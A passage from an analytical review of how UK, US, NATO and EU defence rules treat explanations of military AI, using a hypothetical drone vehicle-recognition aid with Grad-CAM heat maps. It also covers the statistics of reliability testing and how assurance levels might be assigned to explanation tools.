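However, projects must consider security, privacy and intellectual property when they give people insight into a system. A contractor might refuse to release the network's weights, which Grad-CAM needs to compute its gradients. In such cases, the ministry recommends finding another way to understand the system well enough. RISE, the method in the submarine example, would be one possibility because it needs only the images and the resulting scores.

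Paragraph 167 recommends explanations more directly. It advises developers to design every model to be interpretable in a way that suits its context, and to provide appropriate explanations of its output and measures of uncertainty that the various users can understand. Paragraph 123 recommends applying the same principles to user interfaces. The drone aid could follow this advice by showing a heat map and a probability beside each label.

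Neither paragraph recommends checking that the explanation is faithful. Elsewhere the directive warns that believable but incorrect output from generative AI may mislead operators into poor decisions. The warning does not cover explanations, although a believable but incorrect heat map could mislead operators in the same way.

The rules on human factors come closest to setting a quality requirement for explanations. Paragraph 122 requires projects to turn users' needs into requirements with acceptance criteria, and to involve users in testing. For example, a team might require that the heat map lets analysts recognise when a label depends on the background, and set the criterion at eight out of ten such cases. The team chooses both the requirement and the figure, and doesn't have to produce a figure if it never writes the requirement.

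Paragraph 70 could also lead a project to investigate how the recogniser works. Where bias may cause harm, projects must develop ways to monitor and mitigate it that include sufficient understanding of the AI's behaviour. A drone aid that treats muddy trucks as military is biased against civilians who live away from paved roads. Developers could find the cause with a heat map, a blanking test or a review of the training video. The directive does not specify which method to use or how much understanding is sufficient.

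### Confidence in proportion to risk

The UK Ministry of Defence is stricter about performance. Under paragraph 76 of the directive, projects must define performance targets for AI components and demonstrate them with a level of confidence proportionate to the risk of failure. The directive provides no scale for that level of confidence, and the officials who own the risk judge whether the evidence is adequate.

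Paragraph 76 does not clearly apply to a heat map. Grad-CAM calculates heat maps from a learned model but is not itself learned, so a project could class it as ordinary software. A language model that wrote a sentence explaining each label would clearly be an AI component, and the project would have to set targets for it. A project could therefore have to meet different requirements for two explanations with the same purpose.

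The ministry avoids fixed requirements because it says AI systems vary too much and good practice "will look different for each use case". That is a fair reason not to apply one figure to both a heat map for analysts and a fault report for mechanics. The argument is weaker against requiring each project to set and justify its own figure for explanations, since paragraph 76 already requires this for performance.

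Risk also determines who approves a system. Paragraph 88 requires an overall ethical risk rating for each use of AI, based on the impact and likelihood of harm.

| Ethical risk rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or Severe | Second Permanent Secretary (one of the ministry's most senior civil servants), or ministers by exception |
| Major | Defence-level oversight, for example by the ministry's investment approvals committee |
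| Moderate or Minor | The relevant top-level organisation, such as an armed service, which may delegate |

Approval depends on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the controls are in place and work as intended. Under this rule, a project could claim credit for a heat map with very little scrutiny. In the earlier example, analysts missed 80 wrong labels in every 10,000. If the contractor claims that heat maps raise the catch rate from 60% to 80%, the expected number of misses falls to 40, and the lower likelihood might move the aid from Severe to Major. The Second Permanent Secretary would then no longer have to approve it. If the maps instead misled analysts and the catch rate fell to 50%, analysts would miss 100 wrong labels, and a less senior body would have approved the aid.

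Paragraph 87 gives some protection against this by requiring senior leaders to keep adequate and proportionate evidence for their decisions about ethical risk. A sceptical reviewer could use it to ask for trial results with and without the heat map.

The directive also prohibits a project from adopting AI where vague requirements, poor traceability or unpredictable behaviour create too much risk. AI that contributes to weapon effects merits special attention, so a version of the drone aid that triggers attacks would probably also go to the ministry's AI policy unit.

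Two of the directive's recommendations would make a wrong heat map matter less. It recommends that projects identify other sources of information for operators who receive advice from AI, and that a subject expert check output that supports important or risky decisions. For the drone aid, a second sensor may be more useful than a heat map, because it adds evidence about the truck and not just about the network.

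### British guidance since 2024

Part 2 of JSP 936 is supposed to contain the guidance, including the framework for assessing ethical risk, but it does not appear to be public. AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, part of a discussion tool developed with Dstl, listed it in July 2025 as a risk assessment toolkit closed to the general public. AI Knowledge Tree's *The UK's AI Principles* refers to a stakeholder identification tool in its Appendix B, which would help with the analysis that paragraph 61 requires. A small supplier without a contact in the ministry cannot find out whether Part 2 contains a test for explanations.

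The Defence AI Centre, which provides technical guidance within the ministry, published a practitioner's handbook in 2026. According to Whittaker's summary for suppliers in *AI and Defence*, the handbook includes templates for model cards, which are short documents on a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and for system cards, which describe the system around the model. It also sets out the steps of assurance, the evidence for each and how to escalate problems. The material on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote. The summary mentions no test for explanations, but a model card would be a natural place for the contractor to record how it checked the heat maps and where they failed.

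Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the requirements of the JSP 936 directive in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, published in June 2026, and identified eight problem areas. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, these include the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, interaction between humans and AI, and ethics. Cockburn and Farrow consider the directive a foundation for governance but find that its methods, guidance and organisational support need further development. They interpreted the text but did not follow projects through it, so they identify likely difficulties but not how often projects run into them. A heat map raises at least two of the eight problems, because an assessor has to decide whether it is adequate evidence and its value depends on how an analyst uses it.

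The ministry committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. No revised edition appears to be public. In April 2026, the AI policy tracker AGORA still listed version 1.1 in its entry *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*.

Change may come from elsewhere in the ministry. The defence secretary and senior leaders promised to develop a legal and ethical framework for AI in a letter of 10 June, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026). They also plan to explore ways to evaluate any model from any supplier quickly, working with the AI Security Institute. The letter mainly urges faster adoption and does not require explanations. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) warns that rapid investment could undermine security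 without safeguards such as mandatory testing and transparency about how the armed forces implement AI.

### American rules on testing

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires an evaluation of interpretability in the operational testing of AI-enabled systems. In this testing, an agency tries out a system under realistic conditions to judge whether it is effective and suitable for its users. The judgement must draw on interpretability as well as safety, security, the department's five ethical principles and how well people and machines work together. British policy only recommends interpretable design. However, the American provision does not specify how to measure interpretability or how much is enough.

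The manual defines interpretability as the degree to which humans can interpret the model's decisions, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. If a tester applied this definition literally and asked analysts how well they understood the drone aid's labels, an unfaithful map that highlights a truck's canvas cover could score higher than a faithful map that highlights the mud.

Other provisions would let a careful tester do better, because they treat the human as part of the system and call for measuring how often the system performs its tasks correctly. Testers could therefore have analysts review the same video with and without heat maps, then compare how many wrong labels the analysts accept in each case. The manual also requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the earlier datasets and is never seen by developers. The same precaution would make sense for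 heat maps, since a contractor will naturally choose good ones to demonstrate.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, until test procedures for them mature. The drone aid's recogniser falls within the manual's scope. If the contractor replaced the heat map with a written explanation from a language model, that explanation would probably fall outside the scope because generative AI produced it. Testers would then have to evaluate how interpretable the recogniser is without agreed procedures for testing the explanation.

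The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which is responsible for the manual, approves exceptions for the programmes it oversees. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to fewer than 50 government staff in May 2025, which leaves fewer people to question requests for exceptions.

The Pentagon's February 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing, done while the contractor is still building the system. It advises on explainable AI, but a guidebook cannot require a programme to use an explanation method. It also warns that opaque models are harder to test, which is a reason to try an explanation method. If a faithful heat map shows that the recogniser relies on mud, testers know to add dry roads to the next trial. Developmental testing is also a good time to check the heat maps themselves, because the contractor can still change them.

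### Traceability through records

Traceability is one of the five ethical principles for AI that the US Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. It calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its use, and to be able to audit its methods, data sources and documentation.

A programme could meet most of this with good records. If an auditor can establish which video trained the drone aid, who labelled that video and which version of the aid was flying on a given day, the aid is largely traceable in this sense, even though nobody can explain any of the labels it produces. An investigator would need the same records after a strike.

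Lugo and Davis (2026) similarly argue in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* that the harder a model is to interpret, the more a programme needs documents linking its behaviour to data, design choices and operational use. To check whether US rules provide for this, they took an invented AI programme through the planning steps of the Pentagon's main process for buying software and compared it with a conventional software programme. At each step they recorded whether the guidance gave explicit, partial or no support.

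The rules worked well for rapid delivery and general cybersecurity, but the core guidance gave weak or no direction on training data, model traceability and when to retrain. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps, but programme offices had to interpret these themselves, and did so inconsistently. Lugo and Davis's list of the principal documents for software programmes, compiled in November 2025, omits DoD Manual 5000.101. An office working from a similar list could miss the manual's requirement to evaluate interpretability until its testers raised it, when changing the design would be expensive.

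### Directive 3000.09 and its rewrite

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets separate rules for weapon systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. It would cover the version of the drone aid that starts an attack, but would not normally cover the version used as an analyst's tool. The directive requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, to a degree consistent with the consequences of an unintended engagement. It also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand.

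The directive's wording is strong, and it links explanation to the consequences of failure much as an assurance level does. However, it requires personnel to be able to explain the technology, but does not require the weapon to display a reason for each target. An engineer who can describe how the network learned and where it fails might satisfy the clause. The directive has no scale for judging whether that explanation is good enough for a system that could kill someone.

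On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered an update to the directive in a memorandum on AI in national security. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported a 90-day deadline, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put it in early September. A programme office now has to check which edition is in force before it relies on the clause about explanation. A new edition may carry the name Department of War, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says the department has used as a secondary title since September 2025.

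Definitions matter as much as the clause itself, because a new definition could change which requirements apply to a weapon even if its software stays the same. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because of doctrine and policy alone.

Testing may change too. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or reduces human judgement over the use of force. Shorter testing would leave less time to check whether an explanation is faithful. A programme might also offer heat maps in place of trials it no longer has time to run.

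Congress has mainly required the Pentagon to report on its policy. The annual defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision concerns explanations. The act for 2026 sets up a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models across the department, which could eventually include a measure for explanations.

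A Senate panel has since approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), but they are not binding unless they become law. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has adopted a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association, the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

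### NATO and the European Defence Agency

NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists explainability and traceability as one of its six principles of responsible use. Allies commit to AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", partly through review methods and through verification and validation at NATO or national level. Testing therefore counts towards the principle, as it does in Britain. The commitment is political, and each ally decides how to carry it out.

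The UK Ministry of Defence describes its principles as closely aligned with NATO's. In November 2024 it reported that a NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. Such a standard could help programmes by giving allies a common test for explanations. If Britain bought the drone aid from an American contractor, a senior British officer or official responsible for AI would have to be satisfied that it met British policy. Results from an American interpretability evaluation would be useful evidence, but without a common measure the British side would have to work out what counted as a good result.

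NATO commanders can also learn about AI in general from a handbook that JAPCC, a military air power centre in Germany, published in March 2026. It is meant to explain clearly what AI is, how armed forces can use it and what difficulties it brings. This knowledge would help a commander ask whether the drone aid had been used in a region like this one before, which may be more useful than asking why it labelled a particular truck as it did.

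The European Defence Agency, through which EU governments cooperate on military capabilities, published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence in 2025, but a white paper can only recommend explanations, not require them. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. A border police force that bought the drone aid could therefore face a legal duty that an army using the same software would not. EASA's civil aviation guidance is more detailed about explanations than any of these defence rules.

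### The rules compared

| Rule | Mandatory | Advised | Measure or threshold for an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 Part 1 (UK, 2024) | Work out what each group needs to understand; demonstrate performance with confidence that matches the risk | Interpretable models, with explanations and measures of uncertainty suited to each group | None; projects set their own criteria for human-factors requirements |
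| DoD Manual 5000.101 (US, 2024) | Evaluate interpretability as one input to operational testing; generative AI and reinforcement learning excluded | Testing of the AI model on its own, before integration | A definition of interpretability, but no threshold |
| Developmental testing guidebook (US, 2025) | Nothing | Use of explainable AI during development and testing | None that binds a programme |
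| Traceable principle (US, 2020) | Appropriate understanding among relevant personnel; auditable methods, data and documents | Practical methods in a separate toolkit | None |
| Directive 3000.09 (US, 2023; update ordered in June 2026) | Technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain; readily understandable interfaces | Nothing specific to explanations | None; the degree depends on the consequences of an unintended engagement |
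| NATO principle (2021) | A political commitment to understandable and transparent AI | Review, verification and validation by NATO or its members | None |
| European Defence Agency white paper (2025) | Nothing | Measures to make defence AI trustworthy | None that binds a programme |

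## Whether testing alone can justify fielding

None of these rules sets a threshold for explanations, and JSP 936 treats performance as what matters. A programme office might therefore drop the heat maps and field the drone aid on its trial results alone. Armed forces already rely on people, animals and weapons whose inner workings nobody in the field can explain.

### The case against requiring explanations

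The philosopher Nathan Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations matter much less to the people who use military AI than to the people who build it. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, and the guns that defend ships against missiles select targets mainly by speed and heading. Crews need to know when such a weapon will work and when it won't, and training can teach them that without making them engineers. In Wood's view, they need the weapon to be predictable.

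Wood uses the combat assault dog as a model for truly opaque systems. Nobody can read a dog's mind, but a handler who has trained with one can usually predict its behaviour and can tell when it is about to misbehave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in a pet dog, but doubts that a written guide to them would help a stranger much. An animal psychologist might explain dogs in general better than the handler but be worse at predicting this particular dog. Wood would therefore pair each AI system, or small group of systems, with a dedicated handler from training onwards.

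Explanations might even do harm. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read them. If someone does supervise it, a short explanation omits much of what drove the decision, and a full one takes too long to read in combat. Commanders might also conclude that anyone who can read the explanations can operate the system, or treat explainability as a formality. Wood points to the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system had recorded the airliner climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending. Wood blames poor teamwork between people and machines, and thinks a more explainable system would not have fixed that problem.

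The comparison with dogs works less well for the drone aid. A handler sees at once when a dog makes a mistake, but an analyst may never learn whether a truck labelled military belonged to a farmer. A year of using the aid may therefore not make the analyst any better at predicting its mistakes. A dog's habits also change slowly, whereas a contractor can replace the network overnight, and every copy of the new network will make the same mistakes. An office that followed Wood's advice would have to give analysts regular feedback on vehicles whose identity had been confirmed, and retrain the analysts after each update.

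### Target verification, legal review and accountability

Lawyers and ethicists object that testing measures average reliability, while the law of armed conflict applies to each attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

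The aid's average accuracy can be a poor guide to whether its label for a particular vehicle is right. Suppose that 5% of the vehicles in a district are military and that the aid mislabels 2% of the military vehicles and 2% of the civilian ones. Out of 10,000 vehicles, it correctly labels 490 of the 500 military ones, but it also labels 190 of the 9,500 civilian ones as military. So 28% of the vehicles it labels military are civilian, although 98% of all its labels are right.

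An explanation might help an analyst find those 190. But the duty is to verify the target, and a second sensor or a longer look at the truck does that more directly. The case for an explanation is strongest when the analyst cannot look again, but that is also when the analyst is least likely to have time to read one.

Article 36 of the same protocol requires states that adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers would have to judge how the version of the drone aid that starts attacks behaves in untested circumstances. In a 2022 paper that Wood disputes, Blanchard and Taddeo argue that machine learning makes weapons inherently unpredictable. Wood answers that nobody knows exactly what a human scout will do in a tunnel either, and that the useful question is how a system responds to a given input. McFarland and Assaad,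 whom Wood also cites, concluded in 2023 that a weapon that keeps learning in use needs a far more stringent review but is not unlawful by default.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This wording concerns the weapon's effects, so good evidence of how the weapon behaves might meet the standard without explanation methods such as heat maps.

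Accountability after harm is harder to secure through reliability alone. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it. Wood thinks it reasonable to hold a dog's handler responsible for the dog's mistakes, and treats the handler of an AI system the same way. That seems harsh on an analyst who accepted a wrong label caused by a fault only the contractor could have found. To divide responsibility fairly, an investigator has to establish why the aid produced the label and what the analyst could have known. Wood accepts that explanations help people trace faults after an incident.

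Given these objections, the case for fielding a system depends heavily on its predictability, which somebody has to demonstrate before the system enters service. The objections do not establish that an analyst needs an explanation with every label.

### The arithmetic of failure-free testing

Suppose that testers run *n* independent trials and that each has the same probability *p* of failure. One trial succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If no trial fails, the testers can exclude any failure probability that would have made such a clean result very unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5%, they can exclude a failure probability above *p*, at 95% confidence, when

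(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small.

| Failure probability to exclude | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a billion per hour | About 3 billion hours |

Testing a single unit for three billion hours would take about 342,000 years. The 95% means that a system right at the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough.

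Each failure increases the number of trials needed. To rule out a failure probability above 1%, testers need 299 trials if none fails, 473 if one fails and 628 if two fail.

For the drone aid, a failure might be a civilian vehicle that the aid labels military and the analyst accepts. At 100 vehicles an hour, the aid produces 2,995 labels in only about 30 hours of flying, but these can show a failure rate below one in a thousand only if the trials are independent. If the aircraft circles over the same 40 trucks and labels each of them 75 times, the testers have 3,000 labels but perhaps only 40 independent trials, which cannot rule out failure rates below about 7%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) makes the same point about self-driving cars, where one classification often depends on the last and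 independence is at best approximate.

They also found that failure counts not broken down by type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A log for the drone aid should therefore count civilian vehicles labelled military separately from military vehicles labelled civilian.

### The limits of testing for very low failure rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of at most one failure per billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets it fails once every 10 billion hours on average. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. One failure is also too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

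Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took data on six programs whose failure rates fell as programmers removed bugs, and projected the trends. The last bug that had to be removed before a program met the requirement would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program.

They found an exception for software that acts rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. The drone aid could benefit similarly, because a computer can run recorded video through it faster than real time. But somebody must first establish what each vehicle in the video really was, which takes much longer than running the network.

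Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as results arrive. An assessor who starts with no view and sees *t* hours without a failure should give even odds that the next *t* hours will also be free of failures. To give even odds on a billion failure-free hours, that assessor therefore needs to see a billion failure-free hours of testing. If the requirement is a million hours and the budget allows a thousand hours of testing, the assessor must have nearly all of the confidence before the test begins.

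A contractor's good record adds only limited assurance. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor had no prior view of its success rate, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successes in eight attempts, the probability of success on the ninth is 90%.

Littlewood and Strigini also observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. A military system needs sophisticated technology to protect against the enemy, but simple, conservative designs are better for protecting against the system's own faults.

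In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after twenty years and considered their message still valid, but denied having set any fixed numerical limit. What testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. Cheap simulation had made long tests feasible, which left more doubt about whether the simulator was realistic and whether the method for judging each answer was right. In a Dstl paper, *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) likewise concludes that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

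### What prior evidence adds

Later work has concentrated on how to combine tests with what assessors already know. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor makes only a few statements that can be defended, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic belief consistent with them. For example, the assessor might have confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than a small goal ε. The worst case is then a probability θ that it equals ε exactly, and a probability 1 − θ that it lies just above the limit *p*. After *n* trials without failure, confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

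θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied this to the claim that a self-driving car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. The classical formula requires 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

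The same formula works for the drone aid. With a limit of 0.1% and a goal of 0.01%, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 830 clean trials instead of 2,995, and one with 10% needs 5,710.

The 90% is hard to justify. For conventional software, that confidence comes from studying the design. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that if engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, *n* hours without failure can support a prediction of about 10*n* more failure-free hours. They consider it infeasible to understand machine learning well enough to gain such confidence, and recommend surrounding learned components with simpler safeguards. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) similarly rules out assuming that self-driving software is free of faults. The high prior confidence in the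 example from Zhao and colleagues rests on backup systems that do not use machine learning, and the drone aid has no such backup unless the programme adds one.

Even a modest doubt about the prior evidence can dominate the result. Strigini (2025) gives the example of new airliner models, of which 90% have at most one accident in 10 million flights and 10% have one in 100 flights. A passenger who doesn't know which kind a newly certified model is faces a risk of about one in 1,000 per flight, which is 10,000 times the certified figure.

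One response is to begin with limited use. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, a 2021 paper on self-driving cars, sets out the mathematics of starting a system on a small scale and extending its use as it runs without mishap. An armed force could try this with the drone aid in surveillance, where wrong labels do less harm, before letting the labels influence strikes. The evidence would support using the aid in strikes only to the extent that the vehicles and conditions were similar.

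### Why the arithmetic breaks down in war

The formula applies to trials drawn at random from the conditions in which the system will operate. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this demanding even in peacetime, because testers need an accurate picture of how often each situation will arise. Nobody has that picture for a war that has not started. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it for another. In Shaya's study, the network whose accuracy collapsed on new scenes would have passed a long test on the familiar ones.

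An enemy also selects the inputs. Suppose that one vehicle in 5,000 happens to carry a tarpaulin whose pattern makes the aid label any truck civilian. A trial of 2,995 vehicles has a 55% chance of including no such vehicle. If the enemy discovers the pattern and puts it on every truck, a failure that the trial may have missed becomes the normal result. The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 requires plans to test autonomous weapons under realistic conditions that include possible adversarial action, but testers can only try the tricks they think of. Once the contractor retrains the network to defeat the tarpaulin, the old trial results no longer apply to the network in service.

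Testers who cannot randomly sample future conditions usually test at a range of conditions and estimate performance in between. They might fly the aid at 500, 1,000 and 1,500 metres, find accuracies of 97%, 96% and 95%, and infer about 95.5% at 1,250 metres. This inference works for a physical system whose performance changes gradually, but the Department of Defense's testing guidebook warns that it can fail for learned models. The standard statistical methods assume that the response between test points is continuous, and use the variation at those points to bound the error. Learned models can respond very differently to slightly different inputs, so these methods tend to overestimate how predictable the models are and to miss the models' worst behaviour.

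Testers know from physics to expect an aircraft's behaviour to change sharply near the speed of sound. According to the guidebook, a learned model can fail at scattered points throughout its operating range, not just at the edges, and in most cases no theory predicts where. The drone aid might do well at 1,000 and 1,500 metres but badly at 1,250, where a truck covers just enough pixels to resemble something else.

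A finer grid of tests soon becomes impossible to run. Ten conditions (such as altitude, haze and sun angle) with five settings each make nearly 9.8 million combinations.

Random sampling does not require a model to behave smoothly. If 2,995 random trials all succeed, testers can be 95% confident that failures make up less than 0.1% of cases in the population sampled, however those failures are scattered. But the trials don't show where the remaining failures are, and the bound no longer applies if the population changes. A designed grid covers conditions that random sampling would rarely reach, but its results extend to other conditions only if the model behaves smoothly. Because war changes the conditions a system faces, it pushes testers towards designed grids, even though these suit learned models less well because such models may not behave smoothly.

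The guidebook's remedy is to measure average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, it suggests adversarial searches, in which each result determines the next test, and in some cases mathematical proofs that bound a model's errors. Both can reveal problems that a grid would miss. But a search is only as good as its simulated environment, and a proof covers only the inputs that someone has managed to describe mathematically.

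### The gap an explanation might fill

The programme office lacks a reason to expect that behaviour in tested conditions will carry over to untested ones. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much such a reason would reduce the further testing needed. In their example, a car has completed 69 million miles in one city without a fatal accident, and its maker wants to make the same safety claim in a second city. The amount of further driving needed depends on how confident the assessor is that the second city is no more dangerous for the car than the first. The last column shows the results of applying their formula to the drone aid, with 830 clean trials in one valley and the same limit and goal as before.

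| Confidence that the new place is no worse | Further miles without a death (car) | Further clean trials (drone aid) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 242 |
| 80% | 170 million | 2,190 |

At 80% confidence, the aid needs more trials in the new valley than it did in the first, because the assessor began there with 90% confidence that the aid met its goal but now has only a fairly weak belief that conditions are no worse.

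Other evidence can support that belief without explaining the model. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has operated through a winter and will now operate in summer. They assume that adverse situations, such as rain and poor visibility, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so they assign 90% confidence that summer is no worse. They also assume some prior confidence in the car's safety in each season. Under these assumptions, a thousand clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

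The comparison works only if the assessor knows which situations are adverse for the car, and rain is an obvious candidate. For the drone aid, dry ground might be adverse if the network relies on mud. An assessor who had only weather records would class a dry valley as easier. An explanation that revealed the reliance on mud would correct this mistake, and one that showed the network relied on the vehicles themselves would give the assessor a reason for confidence.

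An explanation can provide that reason only if it is faithful and covers the model's general behaviour. A heat map describes one frame, so a thousand heat maps from the first valley still describe only the tested conditions. Using them to infer what the network will rely on in the next valley has the same weakness as interpolating its accuracy. The assessor needs an account of what the network relies on across the whole range of use, including evidence that nothing else, such as mud or shadow, can change the label.

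The features in that account would have to be present and still reliable in the new conditions. If the network recognises military trucks by their wheels and cargo beds, tall crops could hide the wheels and an enemy could cover the beds. The explanation would then give the assessor a reason to expect failure and show testers which disguises to try first.

Finally, the account would have to make predictions that trials could prove wrong. If the network relies on wheels and cargo beds, hiding the wheels should change its labels, but changing the ground should not. Testers can write down such predictions in advance and check them on a few dozen vehicles in conditions they have not used before. Several correct predictions would give the assessor reason to be more confident, though no established method converts such results into a confidence figure such as 99%.

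The table also shows that if convincing but unfaithful heat maps raise an assessor's confidence from 80% to 99%, the programme skips 1,948 trials it needed.

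## Which assurance level applies to an explanation

The programme used its heat maps to justify skipping 1,948 trials. If it had flown them all and used the maps only to brief visitors, unfaithful maps would have done little harm. The evidence an explanation needs therefore depends on how people use it, so the same heat-map generator can need different levels of evidence for different jobs.

MIL-STD-882E, JSP 936 Part 1, DoD Manual 5000.101 and Directive 3000.09 do not assign levels to explanation tools. Military aircraft programmes often apply DO-178C and with it DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools. But DO-330 dates from 2011, several years before Grad-CAM, and has no category for explanations. A programme office therefore has to infer the level from rules written for other purposes.

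### Four steps from claim to level

The following procedure is an inference from civil and military standards, and no authority has adopted it.

1. Name the claim that the explanation supports, such as "the labels depend on the vehicles and not on the ground".
2. Name the credit, meaning the test, analysis or safeguard that the programme would need if it did not have the explanation.
3. Ask what would follow if the explanation were wrong and nobody noticed.
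4. Assign the level that applies to the work or safeguard that the explanation replaces, given those consequences.

Suppose the contractor argues that the network's labels depend on the vehicles because the heat maps highlight them, and wants to cancel two of six flight trials on that basis. If the maps are wrong, a network that relies on mud could enter service and label farmers' trucks as military every wet season. Someone could die, so the evidence that the maps are faithful should be about as strong as the evidence the two trials would have provided.

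The words "and nobody noticed" matter because only some failures are obvious. An analyst will complain about coloured speckle all over the frame, but a smooth, warm-coloured patch over the hull of a truck raises no suspicion even if it is unfaithful. A programme that expects somebody to notice a wrong map should be able to name that person and say what they would compare it with.

EASA (2026) sets out a similar principle for AI-based tools in a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. Tool qualification means showing that people can rely on a tool for the part it plays in producing or checking safety evidence. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. It would be a small step to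 apply this principle to heat maps, but EASA does not do so in the paper.

### Claims that a heat map cannot support

An explanation cannot support some claims, however well it works. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) derives 19 criteria for evidence about self-driving cars from four safety publications. It then scores six kinds of explanation on whether their type of output could satisfy each criterion, regardless of implementation quality. For example, ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, describes a chain of cause and effect from a triggering condition to an error in the system, but a ranked list of important inputs contains no such chain.

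Grad-CAM failed 14 of the 19 criteria, partly satisfied three and satisfied two. A structural causal model, a diagram showing which variables affect others, failed none. Causal methods had the largest advantage in identifying hazards, investigating incidents and managing data.

The scores depend on a strict reading of the standards. Priyadershi and colleagues took "causal" to mean that the evidence must predict the effect of changing something, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. A method can also produce the right type of output with the wrong content. They tested a causal model on 1,996 driving clips with seven kinds of image disturbance, and it never linked fog, rain, motion blur or a blocked sensor to changes in the car's path. A simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips found effects from all seven.

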